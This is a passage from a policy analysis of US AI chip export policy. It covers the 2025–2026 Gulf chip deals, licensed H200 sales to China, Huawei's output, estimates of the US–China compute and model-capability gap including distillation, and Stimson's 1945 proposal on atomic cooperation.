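The periods' different lengths don't explain the slowdown. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period and every eight in the second, and only one appeared in the last 24 years. Still, ten cases is a small sample, and the first seven include the United States, which had the bomb before there was a market. Other conditions also changed, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect in 1970. The Indian records are better evidence because they show the tactic working in particular negotiations.

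On this theory, AI chips should be hard to control, because the United States and China are intense rivals and unlikely to form a cartel. But a buyer also needs a second seller. According to EnterpriseAM, no competitor matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training even in October 2026, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm, which are also American, need the same export approvals. A Gulf state could play Nvidia off against AMD on price, but it needed Washington's permission either way. As long as China had little to sell, Washington could control the supply without the kind of cartel the superpowers had needed.

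### From Microsoft's investment to the May 2025 deals

The UAE's main AI company, G42, had already had to choose between American and Chinese partners. In 2024, it gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the same year and took a seat on its board.

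At that time, Washington was blocking large chip exports to the Gulf because it feared that the chips would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). G42 nevertheless moved away from Huawei, the opposite of what we would expect if refusal drove customers to Huawei. But G42 stood to gain American investment and chips by breaking with China, so this case is better evidence for imposing conditions than for an outright ban.

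The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world at once. It was stricter than the deals that replaced it, but it would not have cut off the Gulf. According to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a foreign company with strong security could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027. Trusted American companies could also each have placed up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one country. Hundreds of thousands of chips could have reached the Gulf in these ways, so Huawei would not have been its governments' only option.

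The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf. The administration preferred to negotiate with each country separately, which it said would be more flexible and help it win business concessions, according to TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*. Each country can then ask for whatever its neighbour got, a problem cartels avoid by giving every buyer the same rules.

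That week, Humain, a new Saudi state company, announced that it would start by buying 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. It planned to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, which would take several hundred thousand chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that the administration was considering letting the UAE have more than a million advanced chips, although the Council on Foreign Relations gave a similar figure for the UAE and Saudi Arabia together. Axios added that it was unclear who would be able to use the chips, or for what.

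### Sacks's argument

David Sacks was the most prominent defender of the deals. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He also wanted Gulf money to pay for American AI infrastructure rather than China's. In a post quoted by DW, he argued that every country would want to join the AI revolution, so America could either pull these countries into its orbit or push them towards China. According to The National (2025), he later asked whether the United States, already facing a hostile Iran on one side of the Persian Gulf, had to "alienate everybody".

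NDTV reports that Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the American lead in advanced chipmaking was shrinking, so countries that couldn't build data centres with American technology might soon build them with Huawei's. Sacks supported security conditions on sales. But he described a choice between American suppliers and Huawei when Huawei had very little to sell.

### What Huawei could have supplied

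In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS in the same administration as Sacks, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Huawei's entire output would have covered at most a fifth of the million chips under discussion, and its chips were weaker than Nvidia's best. Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly.

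Like Mowshowitz, ChinaTalk objected that China needed its scarce chips at home. Beijing might still have thought it worthwhile to export a few thousand, since that would hardly have slowed China's laboratories and could have given Huawei a foothold in a rich market. But a few thousand chips were no substitute for what the United States was offering. For training large models, Huawei's chips were therefore like the offer worth 30, and threatening to buy them should not have gained the Gulf anything.

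Huawei and other Chinese companies were much stronger in everyday computing. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the UAE's government services platform, TAMM, relies on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Fast Company (2025) reports that Gulf imports from China have nearly tripled since 2010, and that China makes most of the physical components needed for the region's AI plans.

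These ties help Sacks's case by making it believable that the Gulf states would buy Huawei's chips if the chips were good enough. The Gulf states could also hold out for longer, like the buyer that gets 30 while it negotiates, because they already had working Chinese services. But the ties also show that Gulf governments buy from both powers at once, and selling them American chips does not necessarily stop them from buying Chinese technology. In October 2026, more than a year after the deals, Huawei's cloud business was still operating in Saudi Arabia.

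### If China catches up later

Supporters of the deals can accept that Huawei had little to offer in 2025 and still say that Washington was right to sell, because changing suppliers is costly and a country that started with Huawei could be hard to win back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying with American chips is worth 50 to a customer, and that Huawei's offer is worth 30 today but will be worth 60 in three years. If the customer spends those years building on American chips, switching might cost it 20, which would reduce the value of Huawei's offer to 40. The threat to leave would still not be credible. If Washington had refused to sell, the customer would have no switching cost, and Huawei's offer would be worth the full 60. This is probably the best version of Sacks's argument, because it works even though China had few chips to export in 2025.

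Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. But the American companies are locked in too, and one that has spent billions on a data centre in Abu Dhabi has a strong reason to lobby for whatever keeps it running.

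Nobody knows how long a country that turned to China would keep buying Chinese chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that AI chips last only three to five years, so a country that bought Huawei's in 2025 would need replacements by about 2030 and could reconsider its supplier then. The country's software and trained staff would last longer than the chips.

The fear of losing customers also doesn't determine how many chips to sell them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that selling tens of thousands over two or three years would support plenty of commercial AI at a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course to build frontier-scale data centres, and a million for one company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. A government that wants to keep a customer could start with tens of thousands.

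### What the Gulf has received so far

The first approvals were much smaller than the announcements. In 2025, Washington allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count one GB200, a slightly older chip, as about 2.5 H100s, so each company's limit was equivalent to at least 87,500 H100s. That is little more than a quarter of what the diffusion rule would have let one secure foreign company buy by 2027.

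BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows government agencies there, including the armed forces, to buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies building in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, can also do so. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have the same right until 6 April 2027. The rule sets no maximum number of chips. Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke.

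Qatar then got a larger allowance than either neighbour received in 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a plan to approve up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

| Country | Planned or discussed in May 2025 | Approved by early December 2026 | Progress by autumn 2026 |
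|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 18,000 Nvidia chips at first, then several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for Humain | Nvidia and AMD systems in use |
| UAE | Possibly more than a million chips, and a five-gigawatt campus | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for G42, then licence-free purchases | First 200 megawatts reportedly almost finished |
| Qatar | A broad economic partnership | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Chip deal announced only in November |

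These are limits and plans, not counts of chips delivered. In Saudi Arabia, Humain had an Nvidia-based cloud and a separate AMD system running by September 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the next 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

The main project in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that an executive at a state-owned AI company said work had never stopped during the war with Iran. The executive also said the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the larger planned campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus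 at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

The UAE may never build the campus as originally planned. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centre zones there. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the country now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead.

American policy is also uncertain. Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Three days later, his Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, which reserves two-thirds of the chips for such companies.

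### Did the offer create the leverage?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the Gulf states had leverage only because Americans had invited them in. The outside-option principle mostly supports him, because the UAE could not get large numbers of frontier chips from anyone else, while American companies could build at home or in allied countries.

The invitation gave the Gulf states new bargaining power. Once American companies had signed contracts and started building in Abu Dhabi, Washington could no longer refuse chips without hurting those companies. The Gulf states would have had this power even if Huawei had never made a chip.

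But Aschenbrenner gave too little weight to what the Gulf could offer. It had plentiful energy and money, and could approve huge projects quickly. The UAE also became a useful military partner. BIS's July 2026 rule justified the UAE's new status by citing its role in the American campaign against Iran, defence ties, investment in the United States and controls on sensitive goods. The rule did not mention Huawei or the risk of losing the UAE to China. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the rule as a reward for the UAE's help in the war. Officials don't always publish all their reasons, but the UAE seems to have won its best terms by helping Washington, without needing to threaten to turn to China.

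The deals may also have had a private motive. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals, and said before the midterm elections that they would investigate if they won Congress. They take control in January 2027. The purchase is one more reason not to assume that fear of China explains the deals, though it doesn't prove influence.

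G42's behaviour suggests that it saw little value in a Chinese alternative. The July rule requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by April 2027 or apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know what would satisfy it. G42 has nevertheless held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If it could get equally good chips from Huawei, it would have little reason to consider giving up control to keep buying Nvidia's. The talks may not lead to a sale, and June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

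### What each side obtained

The Gulf states got access to the best chips available. BIS also removed the UAE from the lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical weapons and missiles, and the UAE government can now buy some military and space equipment without individual licences.

In return, the United States got promises of investment. Sacks said the deals included a "matching requirement" for Gulf spending. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Qatar has agreed to an economic partnership supposedly worth at least $1.2 trillion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that such totals often include projects that were already under way.

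Washington also obtained security commitments. The Qatar deal sets rules on physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. The UAE joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in January 2026 and later pledged, with eight other partners, to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Sacks had said there was "not a risk" of a friend like Saudi Arabia letting the technology fall into the wrong hands. The Center on Global Energy Policy replied that the technology could leak unintentionally, because advanced AI in the Gulf would be an attractive target for China and others.

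The clearest break with China was G42's in 2024, before the May 2025 deals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably the highest it would be for years. They suggested asking the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, end joint military exercises with China and limit Huawei's role in their mobile networks. In October 2026, two of Abu Dhabi's state funds, Adia and Mubadala, were still investing in China, although EnterpriseAM does not name the industries. Gulf governments might have rejected some of these demands, but Huawei could supply so few chips that Washington could have asked for more without much risk of losing them as customers.

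## Selling AI chips to China itself

Supporters of selling AI chips to China argue that Huawei will supply Chinese laboratories if Nvidia doesn't, so a ban only deprives American firms of sales. The Trump administration blocked one Nvidia chip in April 2025, promised to allow it again in July, and approved a much stronger one in December. The results help test this claim, partly because Beijing rejected most of the chips.

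### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls help China's chipmakers. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that he called the controls a "failure" that had fuelled Huawei's rise. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that he told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

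Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them. Every Nvidia order also takes a sale from Huawei, leaving it with less money for research and fewer customers to help it improve. American laboratories stay ahead, they say, because Washington allows only older chips to go to China. By December 2025, officials had accepted much of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they expected limited sales to slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead.

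So Nvidia's case is that refusing is counterproductive, and it assumes that China would become self-sufficient later if it could buy American chips.

Opponents reply that Chinese laboratories lack compute more than anything else. Anthropic, which competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls, says they have world-class talent but too little compute. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland with no such stake, also describes compute as scarce in China. Opponents also argue that China will build up its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". If that is right, Chinese laboratories would benefit from American chips now without coming to depend on them.

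### From the H20 to the H200

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia later designed the weaker H20 to comply. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20 too. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result.

In July, the administration promised to grant the licences after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier denied that the H20 was part of any bargain over Chinese rare-earth minerals, but Hawkins reported that he now called the restrictions "a negotiating chip" in trade talks. Washington got minerals in return, which is a reason to sell the H20 even if China had no substitute for it.

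Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying. Regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that Nvidia had stopped production, leaving about 700,000 chips idle.

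In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, eight months after the US government had blocked sales of the weaker H20 to China. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

BIS published the terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main ones:

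- Sales to China must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

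The rule also covers AMD's MI325X, a roughly comparable chip. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the rule forbids sales to military users. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Washington never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China, although Forkast reported in July that officials were still reviewing a downgraded version called the B30A. Some in Congress don't trust the administration to keep blocking these sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in January, that would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years.

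There are also doubts about how strictly BIS applied its terms. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Kessler told staff to approve some sales over other departments' objections. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times, December 2026) reports a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. He said the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which passed on comments from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether those comments changed anything. The article also reports that a university with deep ties to China's army bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist. If so, the ban on military users may already have failed at least once.

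### How many chips arrived

On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). According to later figures, Washington had approved far more chips than Beijing was willing to let in.

| Stage | H200s and comparable AMD chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
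| BIS approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Beijing might allow in, according to a July report | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Reported to have reached major internet companies | About 10,000 each for several |

The approvals appear in licensing data that a House committee released in November. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Mathur (2026) noted in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the documents still marked these orders as "not shipped".

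The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. China's state planning agency approves each purchase separately and requires companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. Two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said 600,000 chips were waiting there.

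That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. CNA's prices imply that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in mainland China in autumn 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips in servers, and 600,000 chips would cost more than $22 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the reported number may be too high.

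On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cited Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before that. At the end of the month, Nvidia said it would trust the authorities to decide which chips to export to restricted countries and how many, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). This was a clear change, because Nvidia had long lobbied for looser rules.

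Beijing turned the chips away even though China didn't have enough of them. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an H200 server had tripled in a year to more than $900,000 at CNA's exchange rate. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. CNA attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, which must pass through the United States so Washington can collect its 25 per cent.

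According to The Information's July report, which CNA cites, Chinese officials would make exceptions for limited H200 purchases to train models, but wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running finished models. Beijing was letting in American chips where Huawei was weakest and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei. This gives Chinese laboratories much of the help that critics of the sales worry about, but gives Washington little of the dependence that Nvidia promised, because selling chips can create dependence only if the buyer's government allows it.

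### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

Huawei's output has grown quickly. Kessler put its maximum for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips. Tom's Hardware gives a capacity of about 750,000 for 2026, based on a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript is authentic, but if the number is right, Huawei's output may have almost quadrupled in a year.

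But Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Feith argues against the sales, but *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, has similar figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028, even if Huawei's output grows.

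If a B300 is worth about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, these estimates put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast. The 879,868 H200s Washington approved would therefore provide roughly two to six times as much compute as Huawei's whole output for the year, so Huawei could not have replaced them in 2026.

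The same shortage weakens the claim that Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei. In the leaked transcript, Liang said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000, or 8 per cent. Supply, not demand, limits Huawei's sales, because China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough fast memory. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. While the shortage lasts, an American chip mostly adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

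Nvidia's argument will get stronger if Huawei ever has chips it can't sell. Liang reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. Even now, more American chips might lower Huawei's prices and leave it less money to invest, although Beijing could make up the difference with subsidies.

The evidence about training on Chinese chips is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that other developers had begun to train some models on domestic chips, and The American Conservative reported a strong model trained that way in June 2026. Chinese chips can evidently train some good models, but DeepSeek's trouble suggests that a frontier developer would still prefer Nvidia's.

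Hugging Face also noted that Chinese chip production sped up after the American controls, as Huang would expect. But Beijing was pushing for self-sufficiency anyway, so the timing alone can't show how much of this the controls caused. Huang also said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in chips, a claim that has held up less well. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was improving fast but found that major bottlenecks remained. The 2026 production estimates suggest they were right.

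### The compute China has

Published estimates of America's advantage in compute range from about 4 to about 50 times because they measure different things. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares company spending, IFP compares what the leading laboratories can use, and Epoch AI compares where AI compute has ended up.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
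| AI computing power each country makes | About 50 times | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | About 16 times | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% to about 10%, or 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Spending on AI chips by companies in 2025 | About 4 times | AI Futures Project |

America makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China but has only seven times as much. The estimates cover different years, but much of the difference between the two ratios comes from chips that China bought or smuggled. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, including chips that Chinese companies rent.

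Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody can count the shipments that investigators missed. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

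This shows that controls leak, as supporters of sales can point out, but not that enforcement is useless. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips. Smugglers also charge a premium, and AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls. But C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

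China's other large source of AI compute is renting chips in foreign data centres. These chips supply 24 per cent of its total, according to an IFP estimate cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The November rule gives the owners of those data centres until February 2027 to get a licence or drop their larger Chinese customers. If Washington enforces the rule, the amount of compute China loses will show how easily it can replace American chips.

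### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The gap is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models can differ by months depending on which models they compare. Epoch gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6 when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, which put DeepSeek between seven and eight months behind. But an Alibaba model had already scored 145.3 in July, only about three months after o4-mini, though Epoch's margin of error for that score ran from 142 to 148.

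The size of the gap also depends on how catching up is defined. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares models with open weights to those without. The average gap is four months if an open model only has to score close enough that the difference could be chance, and six months if it has to score higher.

The seven-month figure also measures how long ago America reached China's present level, not how long China will take to reach America's, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* When DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 154. Epoch's average doesn't show when a Chinese model would reach 154, especially if the conditions that helped China keep up change.

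ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's dates suggest, because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Benchmarks may also overstate how good Chinese models are. The White House said in an April 2026 memo that models trained on American models' answers could look comparable on selected tests without matching the originals overall. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

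Some recent measurements suggest the gap is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap in scores fell to 6 per cent, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. These trends support the view that China will keep up, but they don't show whether it could do so alone.

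### How much depends on following

A December 2026 ChinaTalk article concludes that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later.

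The higher figure rests largely on IFP's work. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute should alone give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months.

Using evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments with its R1 model, IFP then estimates that China gains 6.5 months from distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's measurement. At 3.25 months per doubling of chips, the gain from distillation equals two doublings, so it helps Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips.

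ChinaTalk works in the other direction, adding IFP's 6.5 months to the observed gap of about seven months to get 13.5. This is close to IFP's 13 months, but it isn't independent confirmation because both results depend on the same estimate of distillation. If ChinaTalk is right that the real gap is two months longer, the sum becomes 15.5 months, which is further from IFP's figure.

The conversion from a compute advantage to a lead in time is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

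ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce. It suspects that the total benefit of following is larger than IFP estimates, because IFP counts only one way of following. Someone who thinks Chinese engineers are unusually efficient would say the benefit is smaller. ChinaTalk doubts this because labs with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American labs.

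The evidence that distillation happens on a large scale is better than the evidence on how many months it saves. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers that describe how developers distill models.

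AI developers can follow a rival's advance quickly even without distillation. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch doubts that such spillovers are large enough to fully close the gap.

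American companies' efforts to block distillation are now testing IFP's estimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work and IFP is right, the seven-month gap should start to widen. If it doesn't, Chinese laboratories probably needed distillation less than IFP thinks, or have found a replacement.

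### What the gap implies for chip sales

China's lag of about seven months behind the United States already reflects the help it gets from American chips and models. The lag seems to support the argument that China will get there anyway, because it suggests that if the United States builds a dangerous capability, China will probably match it within a year or so. But it would be circular to use the lag to show that American help makes no difference.

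The figure of 13 to 14 months excludes the benefit of following American work, but it still assumes Chinese laboratories have the American chips they own or rent, so it isn't an estimate for China working alone. If those chips provide two-thirds of the laboratories' compute, as 80,000 Hours expects for the whole country by the end of 2027, losing them would increase the American compute advantage from 16 times to 48 times. At IFP's rate, that adds about five months, making the gap roughly 18 months. The gap would take years to widen this much, because the installed chips would keep working.

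The same method gives a rough estimate of how much a sale would shorten the American lead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's compute, or the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Delivering all 879,868 approved chips would have raised China's compute by about 35 per cent and shortened the lead by about 1.4 months. Delivering the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have more than doubled China's compute and shortened the lead by about four months, more than half of it. These figures assume China's leading laboratories would get their usual share of the chips. If Beijing gave them more, the effect would be larger.

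An official could reasonably accept the loss of 1.4 months in return for rare-earth minerals. That would defend the trade, but it wouldn't show that the sale changed nothing. In the earlier formula for added harm, the sale changes the delay, which a seller who says "anyway" treats as fixed.

The argument for selling is stronger for uses of AI that need less compute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. Chinese factories can run efficient open models and collect industrial data that other countries don't have. China may well build that kind of AI whatever Nvidia sells. But by the same reasoning, its factories have little need for the H200, and the companies that want it most are training frontier models.

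## Earlier offers to share dangerous technology with a rival

Chipmakers and Gulf rulers profit if Washington believes that China will do it anyway, which is a good reason to be wary when they say so. But Henry Stimson, who oversaw the building of the atomic bomb as US secretary of war, made a similar argument with nothing to sell. In September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, he urged President Truman to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb, partly because the Soviets would sooner or later build their own. They tested one in August 1949, so his case suggests that the argument can be more than a sales pitch.

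### What Stimson proposed

Two months earlier, in July 1945, Stimson had taken nearly the opposite view. He gave Truman an unofficial paper in which he advised going slowly with any disclosure and looking for ways to use America's head start to bring about political reform in Russia. By September he had decided that this wouldn't work because the Soviets would resent any demand for internal change.

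In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), Stimson argued that because Britain was already a partner in the bomb, leaving the Soviets out would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He thought the Soviets would learn to make the bomb in four to twenty years, and that the exact date mattered much less than whether they were willing partners by then.

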